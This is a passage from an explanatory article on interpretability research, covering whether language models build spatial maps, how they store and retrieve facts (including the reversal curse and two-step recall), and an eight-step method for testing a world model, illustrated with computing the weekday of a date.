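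The models reliably continued the walk with a neighbouring word when the walk was part of their own unfinished reply. They did much worse when it was in the user's message, where a few formatting tokens separated it from the answer. The activations reflected the grid equally well in both cases.

In a harder test, the prompt contained the walk and several examples of a rule, such as replacing each word with the one two rows below it. The model had to apply the rule to a new word. On a four-by-four grid, accuracy was about 40% for moves of one or two rows. For moves of one row, a model could get about 30% by guessing among the pairs it had seen in the walk. When the prompt gave every word's coordinates, some models exceeded 75%, so the rule was not the main obstacle. The activations for words in the examples also reflected the grid less accurately than those for the same words in the walk.

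Lepori and colleagues call such representations *inert*, meaning that a probe can find them but the model doesn't use them for the task. They could be a by-product of attention. In a random walk, the words just before a given word are mostly its close neighbours on the grid. If attention mixes some information about them into that word's activations, neighbouring words will end up with similar activations, whether or not any later layer uses that information.

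The researchers also tested GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, four reasoning models from 2025 that write out intermediate steps. Some did much better than the open models when the words lay along a line, but accuracy fell sharply on grids. The two Gemini models scored nearly perfectly when the prompt gave the coordinates. They usually identified a walk as coming from a grid, though the researchers accepted this answer without checking which word belonged where. Removing the written reasoning made Gemini 2.5 Pro perform worse but sometimes made Flash perform substantially better.

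### Positions in a described scene

Models might do better when the prompt states spatial relations in words. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* examined Llama 3.2 3B's activations on sentences such as "The cup is above the table." The researchers averaged the activations for each relation and reduced them to the three dimensions in which they varied most. At layer 24, "above" and "below" pointed in nearly opposite directions in this space. The vector for "diagonally above and to the right" almost coincided with the sum of those for "above" and "right", and the average cosine similarity across four such combinations was 0.99. In the full activations it was only 0.40, so the sum leaves out a good deal of what the activations for a combined phrase contain.

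The paper's edits of object positions used these directions at the last token, just before the model named a spatial relation, and rarely worked for "behind". The edits may have made the word "above" more probable without moving anything in the scene. A stricter test would be to move the cup and then ask the model where it is relative to a third object.

A model has to make many local relations consistent with each other to assemble a map. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* tested models on mazes and found that their written reasoning covered 96% to 99% of the relevant content. However, the models handled each question about distances separately instead of building on earlier answers, and their results depended heavily on the format of the maze. *Can LLMs See Without Pixels?* (2026) tested models on detailed text descriptions of visual scenes. Leading models similarly did well on local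 questions but worse when the whole scene had to be consistent, though explicit spatial reasoning improved their results significantly.

*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) looked for the missing information inside models. Linear probes recovered the most spatial information from the middle layers and much less near the output. As in the chess networks, the last layers may no longer need it. Orientation was hard to recover in every layer, with an R² below 0.15, and the models performed near chance on questions about it. This could be one reason why models fail to form a coherent map. In a description of a route, "left" depends on which way the traveller is facing, so a model that loses track of orientation can interpret the next instruction correctly and still put the next landmark on the wrong side of the street.

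## Stored facts, and what training data reveal about each task

A model can learn which box holds the watch from the story, but it can answer "When did USTC Hackergame start?" only if its weights already contain the year. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) uses this contest, a hacking competition that began in 2014 at a Chinese university, as an example of knowledge a model has to store. General knowledge narrows the choice, since few institutions are more than 500 years old, but picking one year out of 500 still takes about 9 bits. As with birthdays, no rule can replace a list of such facts, so a look-up table is the right solution.

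If nothing can compress these facts, better training methods shouldn't help a model of a given size hold more of them. On many benchmarks, newer models match much larger, older ones, and one estimate has capability per parameter doubling every three and a half months. Li wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity and found that accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of model size across 93 open models (R² = 0.91). Among 100 models with known release dates, accuracy at a given size rose by only 0.13 percentage points a month, compared with the 1.29 points predicted by the doubling estimate. The observed rise was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Li had discarded questions that a weaker reference model answered and a stronger one missed. This builds some of the relation between accuracy and size into the test, but it doesn't obviously explain the flat trend over time.

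### Two bits per parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained networks only on invented biographies to measure how many facts a network can hold. Each person had a random date of birth (from 67,200 possibilities), birthplace (200), university (300), subject (100), employer (263) and pronoun (two). Recording these details takes about 48 bits per person, plus a few for the name. The biographies also gave each person's work city, but this was always the city of the employer's headquarters, so a network could store it once per employer instead of once per person.

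After the networks had seen each fact 1,000 times, usually in varying wording, they held about two bits of knowledge per parameter. At that rate, a network with 100 million parameters can store facts about nearly 4 million people. The figure hardly depended on the architecture, and even networks without feed-forward layers came close to it. Morris and colleagues found a higher figure, 3.6 bits per parameter, but they measured how well networks stored particular random sequences, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li measured facts that the network could also use to answer questions. They estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits of knowledge, more than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks contain.

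Ordinary training is less efficient. Networks that saw each fact only 100 times stored about one bit per parameter. When seven eighths of the training text was junk, their capacity for useful facts seen 100 times fell by a factor of 20. Putting a special token in front of every useful passage limited the drop to a factor of two, apparently because the network learned which text was worth storing.

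### How a model retrieves a fact

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced how two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, retrieve facts. For each model, they used about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the answer is "Apple".

Feed-forward parts in the early layers add information about the subject to the activations at the subject's last token, before the model combines the subject with the question. The researchers converted these activations directly into scores for words to see what information they contained. For "Iron Man", the top words in GPT-2 included "Marvel", "Avenger", "Stark" and "armor". In the later layers, nearly half of the 50 highest-scoring words came from Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, compared with 4% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J for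 the average of the subject's starting embeddings.

Information about the relation, "is owned by", then moves to the last token of the prompt. Finally, attention in the upper layers picks out the attribute that fits the relation. When the researchers stopped the last token from attending to the subject in these layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words had its greatest effect in earlier layers, where it cut the probability by 35% to 45%. In about 70% of cases, attention heads extracted the answer, and many of these heads stored pairs of subjects and attributes in their own weights. This general procedure draws on separate entries for separate subjects.

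### Facts stored in one direction

A model can retrieve an answer starting from the subject only if it has stored the answer under that subject. To name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, it must have stored "Tom Cruise" under her name, and training on text that introduces her as Tom Cruise's mother may not accomplish this. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Reversal Curse* that models often lack such reverse associations.

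Researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, each worded 30 ways, that put the description before the name, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The model produced the right name 96.7% of the time when given the description, but the right description only 0.1% of the time when given the name. For another set of facts that put the name first, the model assigned the correct name no higher a probability than a random name when given only the description.

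GPT-4 could name a parent for 79% of the celebrities the researchers asked about, but given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. This result is more tentative, because outsiders don't know which facts appeared in which order in GPT-4's training text. The model could reverse a fact when it was in the prompt, so the problem lay in what training had stored. A fair test also needs a relation that has an inverse, as *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out. "Tom Cruise is an actor" doesn't have one, because knowing that someone is an actor isn't enough to identify him as Tom Cruise.

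Even web-sized training text may state a rare fact in only one order. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, attribute this to Zipf's law, the tendency of a few items to account for most occurrences while the rest are rare. They propose training on each passage both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact.

### Why the reverse entry stays empty

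Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, explain the failure mathematically for a one-layer transformer. They show that, under certain assumptions, training leads to the weights that fit the data with the smallest *nuclear norm*, a measure of a matrix's size that favours matrices with repeated structure. A simplified version with two names, leaving out the words for the relation, shows what follows from this. Let each column stand for a name in the prompt and each row for a name in the answer, with Alice first and Bob second. "Alice's husband is Bob" requires a 1 in Alice's column and Bob's row. The reverse fact would be the number x:

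[0 x; 1 0].

The semicolon separates the rows. The nuclear norm of this matrix is 1 + |x|, which is smallest when x = 0, so the model learns nothing about the reverse fact. Now add two apparently useless sentences, "The name of Alice is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob". They put a 1 in each of the remaining places:

[1 x; 1 1].

For x between 0 and 1, the norm is now √(5 − 2x + x²), which falls from 2.24 at x = 0 to 2 at x = 1. The two rows are identical at x = 1, so the smallest solution includes the reverse fact. When Ma and colleagues added sentences of this kind to the fine-tuning data of a language model with a billion parameters, the share of reverse questions it answered rose from almost zero to 50%.

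A different training objective can also help. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on one reversal test for GLM, a model that learns by filling in blanks, and 0% for Llama. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) asked whether a model that passes such tests has stored one fact it can use in both directions. They compared two types of model. The first type fills in blanks. The second predicts the next token, and it received each sentence with some words hidden, followed by the full sentence. Most facts in the training data appeared in both orders, and the tests used facts that had appeared in only one.

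| Test | Filling in blanks | Next token, with hidden words | Without ever hiding the name to be recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented relations | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons of nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The last column suggests that a model can recall a name only after it has been trained to predict that name. Ma and colleagues' result fits this too, since "The name of Alice is Alice" makes the model predict "Alice".

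Even the successful models seemed to store a fact and its reverse as two separate entries, rather than apply a rule for reversing facts. The activations for the two were far apart. To look for a consistent step from one to the other, Coda-Forno and colleagues subtracted the activations for the reverse from those for the original, then trained a linear probe to recognise such differences. In the next-token models, the probe could not tell them from differences between unrelated facts. In the networks that fill in blanks, it mainly confused them with differences between facts about the same subject. A nonlinear connection remains possible.

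### What current models can recall

The reversal curse is much weaker in recent models. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it in its original context, either by completing the passage or by answering a question placed after the passage. They then asked about the fact on its own, in both directions. When GPT-5 had to reply at once, it correctly answered 82.9% of the direct questions and 74% of the reverse questions about facts it had stored. Letting it write out its thinking first narrowed the gap from nine points to two.

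GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without thinking they couldn't reliably recall about a quarter to a third of them. Rare facts were the hardest to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least visited pages and could recall 63.3% of those it had stored. For the most visited pages, it had stored 99.5% and could recall 84.6% of those. Li's test would count a stored fact as missing if the model couldn't recall it, so it may underestimate what models hold. But Wikipedia contains relatively prominent facts, and Li found that even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters couldn't reliably identify the field and work of computer scientists with 10 to 50 citations.

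Reverse questions were no harder than direct ones in multiple-choice form. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models have the association in both directions and merely fail to retrieve it. But a model that stores the association in only one direction could produce the same result. If the question is which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, and "Oasis" is among the options, the model can look up Oasis, find the club and accept the answer, even with nothing stored under the club's name. Thinking might help in the same way, by letting a model propose several bands and check each one.

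### From Dallas to Austin

Some questions can be answered by combining two stored facts. To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model can look up Dallas's state and then that state's capital, or it can store a direct association between Dallas and Austin. For 1,000 cities and ten facts about each state, direct associations take 10,000 entries, while the two-step method takes only 1,500, with 1,000 for the cities and 500 for the 50 states.

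Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that Claude 3.5 Haiku used both methods in a single answer. In one route, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". A direct route from Dallas to Austin also contributed. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left those for naming a capital largely unchanged. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". The two-step route could therefore determine the answer even though the prompt still said "Dallas". This is one hand-picked example, and the researchers say their method gives a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

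*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic introduced in *A global workspace in language models* (July 2026), extends the result to more questions and larger models. For each word in the vocabulary, the researchers found a direction in the activations that makes the model more likely, on average over a thousand texts, to produce that word now or later. These directions let them read and swap concepts the model hasn't mentioned. When the prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the direction for "spider" was active in the middle layers. Replacing it with the direction for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6.

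On 50 two-step questions, such exchanges produced the predicted answer in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Exchanging the middle concept took effect earlier in the network than exchanging the answer, by about 17% of the network's depth, so the model evidently used the concept before it had the answer. This makes it less likely that the "spider" direction worked only because it already contained some of the answer, "8". When an exchange failed, the model may have relied on a direct association, or the direction may have captured the concept poorly.

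The model can also sometimes use one representation of a concept to answer several questions, without needing a separate copy for each. The researchers replaced the model's representation of "France" with that of "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the model gave the correct answer for China each time. In 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps worked 76 times, or 101 times with a stronger edit. They worked best for countries and poorly for numbers.

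When the researchers removed the ten most active of these directions at each token, accuracy on two-step questions fell to almost zero in the most severe version of the test, while accuracy on multiple-choice questions about facts hardly changed. The paper therefore classes one-step recall as automatic. But scores on TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer itself, also dropped sharply, so the line between automatic recall and reasoning is less clear than that label implies.

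*Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* finds evidence that transformers must learn each fact twice to answer two-step questions without writing out the steps. This is probably because information passes through the layers only once per token, so the fact for the second step must be available in a later layer than the fact for the first. Even with every fact stored twice, the example with 1,000 cities would take 3,000 entries instead of 10,000. If the model writes out the steps, one copy of each fact is enough, because it can write "Texas" and start again from the first layer.

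### Which documents affect an answer

Researchers can also compare tasks by looking at the training text. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) used influence functions, which estimate how much a document raised or lowered the probability of an answer, without retraining the model. The study compared factual questions with three kinds of simple mathematical problem, using two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and a sample of 2.5 billion tokens from their training text.

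Each factual question depended mostly on its own set of documents, and the most influential ones often contained the answer. Mathematical problems of the same kind tended to depend on the same documents. These usually didn't contain the answer or the intermediate results, but many showed how to solve such a problem with a formula or computer code. One would expect this pattern if the models stored facts separately and learned a procedure that covered many problems. But the sample was only a small part of the training text, and influence functions are approximations.

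An earlier study, *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (Razeghi, Logan and colleagues, 2022), found signs of memory in arithmetic as well. The researchers tested GPT-style models on arithmetic and unit conversion, and counted how often the numbers in each problem occurred in the Pile, the models' training text. In some cases, accuracy was over 70 percentage points higher on problems with the most common 10% of numbers than on those with the rarest 10%. A model that had memorised common sums would show this pattern, but so would one that had a general method and represented rare numbers poorly. Common numbers also tend to be small or round, which makes them easier to work with.

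These models are now old, and frequency can't matter as much for arithmetic in the best current models. The leading models that correctly multiplied pairs of nine-digit numbers in June 2026 had probably never encountered most of those numbers in training. Frequency still makes a large difference to the recall of facts, as Calderon and colleagues' results show.

### Familiar tasks with altered rules

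Addition in an unfamiliar number base tests whether a model has learned a general method or habits that fit only ordinary arithmetic. In base 9, each column carries at nine instead of ten. To add 36 and 47, we start with 6 + 7, which is thirteen, or one nine plus four, so we write 4 and carry 1. The next column gives 3 + 4 + 1 = 8, and the answer is 84. A model that adds in base ten will answer 83.

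*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) tested two-digit addition in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16 as well as base 10. Bases 8 and 16 are common in computing, while 9 and 11 are rare, so the comparison also shows whether familiarity matters. To check that a model understood the base, the researchers separately asked it which number comes after a given one. Addition was one of 11 altered tasks. According to *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023), the results showed that GPT-4, Claude and PaLM-2, the leading models of that time, had some abstract ability but often relied on narrow procedures that didn't transfer well.

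A model that fails at addition in base 9 could still have learned a method for adding numbers of any length, with "carry at ten" built in, rather than memorised individual sums. Claude 3.5 Haiku's features for pairs of last digits aren't stored answers to whole sums, but they would be wrong in base 9 whenever a column added up to nine or more. The test measures how much of a procedure a model can change when instructed. People who add fluently in base ten also slow down and make mistakes in base 9.

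Two studies from 2025 found that fairly small models tend to fall back on what they already know when a problem changes the rules or facts. *MatheMagic* (2025) gave models examples of arithmetic with altered rules. Qwen2.5 32B partly adapted, but it still gave the ordinary answer more often than chance would explain, and less capable models did so even after many examples. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested models trained with reinforcement learning on problems whose premises contradict known facts. Accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% for a model with 7 billion parameters, and from 64.2% to 36.0% for one with 3 billion. The written reasoning showed the models returning to what they already knew instead of applying the new premise. The scores in both studies are a poor guide to how the leading models of late 2026 would do, because those models are far larger.

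The AI models that proved open mathematical conjectures in 2026 can't have copied stored proofs, because none existed. But the proofs don't show whether the networks found the steps using general procedures, a very large store of known results and techniques, or both.

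## How to examine a new domain

A language model that gives Sunday as the weekday of 20 July 1969 may have stored the answer, since many accounts of the first Moon landing mention it, or may have calculated it. Naming the weekday of a date is a convenient example because the exact rule is short, a complete table is small, and some dates appear in text far more often than others. Steps 4 and 6 of the eight-step procedure below require access to a model's activations, but anyone who can query a model can do most of the others.

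### 1. Specify the states and transitions

The researcher first writes down the states of the domain and the transitions between them. In the Gregorian calendar, the pattern of leap years repeats every 400 years. According to Project Nayuki, a programming website, that period has 365 × 400 + 97 = 146,097 days. This is a whole number of weeks, so the weekdays repeat as well. The calendar therefore has 146,097 states, and the basic transition is to the next day.

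Some questions require a model to distinguish fewer states than others. To predict tomorrow's weekday, a model only has to distinguish the seven days of the week, but the weekday of the same date next year also depends on whether a 29 February falls in between. If a network had been trained only on questions about tomorrow, a probe's failure to find leap years in it would not be evidence that it lacks a world model.

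It also helps to list the different procedures that give the right answer. *Table-Based Encodings for Conway's Doomsday Algorithm* (Wollin, 2026) describes a method from 1973 that adds three numbers: an anchor for the century, an offset for the year, and an offset for the month and day. *Using Simple Linear Models with Truncation to Determine the Gregorian Day* (Iversen, 2025) uses another method, which counts the days since Friday 15 October 1582, when the calendar came into use, and takes the remainder after division by seven. The two methods always agree, but a network that counted days would have no century anchor for a researcher to find. The list helps researchers decide what to look for, but it isn't evidence about a network.

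### 2. Estimate the size of a table, a rule and a rule with exceptions

Each weekday takes log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits, so a table of the whole cycle takes about 410,000 bits. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, it would fit in about 114,000 parameters. The rule can be written as

weekday = (d + t + y + ⌊y/4⌋ − ⌊y/100⌋ + ⌊y/400⌋) mod 7,

where d is the day of the month, y is the year, the brackets mean "round down", and 0 stands for Sunday. The number t comes from a list with one entry per month (0, 3, 2, 5, 0, 3, 5, 1, 4, 6, 2, 4), and January and February count as part of the previous year. For 20 July 1969, the sum is 20 + 5 + 1969 + 492 − 19 + 4 = 2471, which is exactly 353 weeks, so the day is a Sunday. As computer code, the rule and its list take about 50 characters, or 400 bits, a thousandth of the table.

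A learner could also find a partial rule. From March 1900 to February 2100, every fourth year is a leap year and the calendar repeats every 28 years. A learner that knew only this period could replace the terms containing 100 and 400 with a constant and never make a mistake. Over the full 400-year cycle, this shorter rule is wrong for about 73,000 dates. Storing those dates one by one would take about 205,000 bits, while the two missing terms take about 112 bits. If each corrected date saves 2.8 bits, the terms make up for their length once the training text contains 40 dates that the shorter rule gets wrong.

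A model with billions of parameters has room for any of these solutions, so we can't use their sizes to tell which one it learned. But each solution leads to different predictions. The table lists these predictions, not experimental results.

| Test | Stored dates | Partial rule (a leap year every four years) | Full rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous dates | Right if text often gives the weekday | Right for 20 July 1969; Sunday instead of Tuesday for 14 July 1789 | Right |
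| Recent dates | Accuracy rises with the number of mentions | Right, however obscure the date | Right, however obscure the date |
| Far-future dates | About one in seven right | Wrong by the same amount for a century at a time; Saturday instead of Friday for 25 December 2150 | Right |
| Leap years | No change in accuracy at the end of February | Right for 2028; accepts 29 February 2100 and is a day out from then on | Right, including 2000 and 2100 |
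| Edited activations | Changing one date's answer leaves its neighbours alone | Changing the year's offset moves every date in that year | The same, and changing the century's anchor moves the whole century |

### 3. Measure what text statistics already provide

Han and Liu (2026), in *Compute the Interactions, Not the Attributes*, asked several open models for the weekdays of 100 dates. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 21%, compared with 14% if all seven weekdays were equally common. The wording of a question can also reveal the answer. A model can give the weekday of "Thanksgiving 2031" without knowing the calendar, because American Thanksgiving always falls on a Thursday. For models with public training text, a researcher can count how often each test date occurs near each weekday and check whether accuracy follows the counts.

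Another baseline uses static word embeddings, as Barenholtz did for places. One would average the vectors for "20", "July" and "1969" and fit a linear probe to the result. This should work badly for weekdays, because the probe scores each weekday by adding separate contributions from the day, the month and the year, and no such sum gives the right weekday for every date. If a probe on the model's activations does much better, something in the model has combined the three. The model's score is no evidence for a world model if a baseline matches it, and even a model that does better may still be using a larger look-up table.

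### 4. Probe, with controls

The researcher now fits a probe to predict the weekday from the activations at the end of a date, before the model outputs the day. Even an accurate probe may have learned the calendar from its training labels.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measured how much a probe can learn for itself. The real task was to identify each word's class, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. For the *control task*, Hewitt and Liang gave each word in the vocabulary a random class that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. No network could have learned these labels from text, so a probe can succeed only by memorising them. They defined a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

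| Activations and probe | Real classes | Random classes | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, layer 1, linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 1, nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 1, nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| ELMo, layer 2, linear | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Untrained layers, linear | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

The large nonlinear probe was hardly more accurate than the linear one on the real task but far better at memorising. The last row shows why researchers also test untrained networks. Hewitt and Liang put random layers on top of ELMo's learned word vectors, and the probe's accuracy was within a percentage point of its accuracy on the trained network, because a word's identity reveals much about its class. The difference in selectivity suggests that the probe on ELMo's second layer relied less on recognising individual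 words.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that such control tasks don't resemble language. In them, "love" would always be a noun or always a verb, and the ideal solution is pure memorisation. For dates, a scrambled calendar could avoid part of this problem by keeping the arithmetic but giving every year and month a random offset. A powerful probe that does the calculation itself should learn the scrambled calendar about as easily as the real one. If the network has already worked out the weekday, the probe should learn the real calendar much more easily.

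A control probe should also have access to any shortcut the real probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether inserting an activation from a model's written reasoning will lead the model to the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among activations from the same position and fitted control probes to them. All 50 real probes did better than their controls, with an average AUROC advantage of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B (an AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). With dates, one could shuffle the weekdays within each year.

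An irrelevant phrase can serve as a control. Earlier researchers had found that mentioning a time of day moves a weekday's activations slightly towards the day before or after. Gupta and colleagues measured shifts of at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. They found that phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. It uses the prequential code described earlier, so a probe that needs many examples gets a long code even if it ends up accurate. On ELMo's word vectors, a probe was more accurate on random classes (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), but the random classes took 302,000 bits to send and the real ones 173,000. Accuracy ranked the two tasks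 wrongly in eight of ten versions of the probe, and code length in none. Code length also separated trained from untrained networks more clearly. In another test of word classes, accuracy was 97.8% for ELMo and 95.7% with random layers, while code lengths were 192,000 and 294,000 bits.

A code that uses no information about the calendar takes about 28,000 bits to record the weekdays of 10,000 dates. If a probe could read the weekday reliably after training on 100 dates, the code would shrink to a few hundred bits.

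These controls show whether a quantity is easy to read from the activations because of what the network learned. They don't show that the network uses the quantity, or even that the network can do the task. According to *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), GPT-2 arranges the weekdays in a circle but fails at prompts such as "Two days from Monday is".

### 5. Hold out whole regions

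If a researcher picks test dates at random, nearly all of them will have very similar dates in the fitting set. 22 July 1969 may not be in the fitting set, but another date from that month that falls on the same weekday probably will be. Holding out whole years is only a little better, because there are just 14 different calendars. A year can start on any of seven weekdays and may or may not be a leap year. For example, 2027 has the same calendar as 1999.

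To tell the full leap-year rule from the 28-year pattern, the researcher has to hold out all dates after February 2100, when the pattern breaks. The test is fair only if the fitting set includes an earlier break, such as the missing leap day in 1900, because nobody could infer from the years 1901 to 2099 alone that 2100 will not be a leap year.

*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024) shows how much the choice of held-out data can matter. Its transformers learned to combine facts in new ways on examples from the same distribution as their training data, but still failed on out-of-distribution examples after 2 million training steps. The mix of training examples affected the outcome more than the number of examples did.

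Researchers who train their own network can leave a region out of the training text. If they use an existing model, they can usually leave the region out only when fitting the probe, so the model may have stored the answers even if the probe predicts them correctly. Failure isn't conclusive either, because a linear probe may extrapolate badly from a good map, as the longitude example showed.

### 6. Intervene

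The simplest intervention is to erase a quantity and see whether the model does worse. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) did this with BERT, an early transformer that fills in hidden words. The method fits a linear probe, removes the directions the probe used from the activations, and repeats until no new probe does better than guessing.

Probes trained on BERT were about equally accurate at identifying a word's class (84.4%) and whether it begins a phrase (85.5%), although guessing would score 32% on the first task and 59% on the second. Erasing the information about word class reduced BERT's accuracy at predicting hidden words from 57.0% to 33.3%. Erasing the information about where phrases begin reduced it only from 57.7% to 56.9%. BERT was therefore making little use of the phrase information at the point where it was erased, although a probe could read it there.

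Erasure experiments also need controls. Removing the same number of random directions lowered accuracy only to 54.6%, so the damage came mainly from losing the word's class. When Elazar and colleagues supplied the correct class again and retrained the final step, accuracy recovered fully. For grammatical relations between words, the same repair raised accuracy only to 20.5%, so the erasure had destroyed other information as well.

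*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) tracks the gap between what probes can read from a model and what the model uses in its outputs during training. The study covers six Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points in training and on four kinds of task. After 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, linear probes could read the correct answer almost perfectly (an AUROC of at least 0.99). The models' outputs took much longer to reflect it. In the largest model, the AUROC of its outputs rose from 0.52 to 0.91 during training.

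Xun then added the probe's direction to the activations, which should have pushed the models towards the correct answer. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training stage, this had no more effect than adding a random direction of the same length. In four of the other five, all within the first 2,000 steps, it pushed the models away from the correct answer. The only significant push towards the correct answer was in the largest model at step 8,000, and it had disappeared by step 16,000.

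According to the paper's subtitle, representations "become readable before they become causal". The results support the early readability better than the later causal role, since these edits didn't work reliably in the fully trained models either. The failures are weak evidence, though, because Xun changed only one direction at one place in the network, and in the two largest models the measurement noise was larger than any effect in the study. The study has no results from before step 1,000, so it doesn't show how much a probe could read from an untrained network. A replication with two OLMo-2 models gave similar but weaker results.

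Editing can test more precise predictions than erasing. Conway's method gives 1970 an offset one higher than 1969, so raising the offset by one should move the model's answer for every date in 1969 to the following weekday, even for dates that no text mentions. Replacing the whole representation of 1969 with that of 1970 would be a weaker test, because a model with a table could look up the entry for 1970.

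Feucht and colleagues made a similar edit in Llama 3.1 8B with questions such as "What is four months after March?" They fitted probes to ordinary sums and used them to change the model's internal total from 7 to 6, which should change the answer from July to June. Such edits generally moved the answers for months, weekdays and hours towards the predicted ones. The edits had to be ten times the natural strength, so the model probably uses other information too. But since the probes were fitted to a different task, their success is good evidence that the model uses a shared procedure for both tasks.

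An edit should also produce activations that could occur naturally. In about 33,000 excerpts from web pages, Gupta and colleagues found that activations for days of the week formed seven clusters with nothing between them. An edit that puts the activation halfway between Wednesday and Thursday may therefore show more about how the network responds to unnatural activations than about how it represents time.

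### 7. Test rare, altered and long inputs

Models that store answers and models that apply rules behave most differently on inputs that rarely appear in text. Han and Liu compared weekdays with the Chinese sexagenary cycle, which gives each day one of sixty names in a fixed order. To find a day's name, one counts the days from a known date and takes the remainder after division by sixty. This rule is about as simple as the one for weekdays, but far less text states its results.

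When models with at least 4 billion parameters had to answer immediately, they named 34% to 84% of the weekdays correctly but only 0% to 4% of the sexagenary days for the same dates. Most of their wrong weekdays (62% to 96%) were one day off, compared with 33% for random errors. Han and Liu think this suggests that the models recall associations between dates and weekdays instead of counting days. The gap between weekday and sexagenary accuracy fits that view, but a model using Conway's method would show the same gap, because that method never produces the total number of days. A partial rule that mishandles leap days would also lead to errors of one day. Comparing famous and obscure dates from the same year would help to separate these explanations.

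Some models could do the sexagenary task when given time to reason. Qwen3.8-27B got 86% right and Claude Opus 5.5 got 98%. This shows that they can carry out a procedure in writing, but not that they have one that works within a single pass through the layers.

Far-future dates are a natural test of the weekday rule. In *SPAN* (2025), a benchmark for converting dates between calendars, models did much worse on future dates than on past ones. This may be because the training data contains less text about future dates, or because of how the tokenizer splits them. *Date Fragments* (2025) found that accuracy was up to 10 percentage points lower on historical and future dates that the tokenizer split into many pieces. A fair comparison would use past and future years that the tokenizer splits in the same way.

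Leap years are worth testing separately, because *Test of Time* (2024) found that models from that year often miscounted them when working out the time between two dates. Researchers can also change the rule, as in the base-9 tests, by asking about a calendar with a leap year every five years. For a long input, they can ask what day of the week comes a million days after a Monday (Tuesday). They can also check consistency, as the behavioural scores for street maps do. Questions about "1 March 2100" and "the day after 28 February 2100" should get the same answer.

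If a model succeeds on all these inputs, it is very unlikely to be using a look-up table. Failure is harder to interpret, because a single faulty step can make every answer wrong.

### 8. Find which part failed

To name the weekday of a date, a model has to read the date, supply the anchor and offsets, add them, divide by seven and turn the remainder into a name. The pattern of errors can show which step is failing. If every date in a century is off by the same number of days, the anchor is probably wrong. If the errors begin on 1 March, the model is probably mishandling the leap year.

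Han and Liu could see this kind of failure in the models' written reasoning. To find the sexagenary name of a day, a model has to count from a date whose name it has stored. The Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters almost never stated such a date with its correct name. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B could count the days, but it usually started from a date it had stored with the wrong name. When it had more room to reason, 39% of its wrong answers were exactly what a correct count from its wrong starting point would give, compared with 6% expected by chance.

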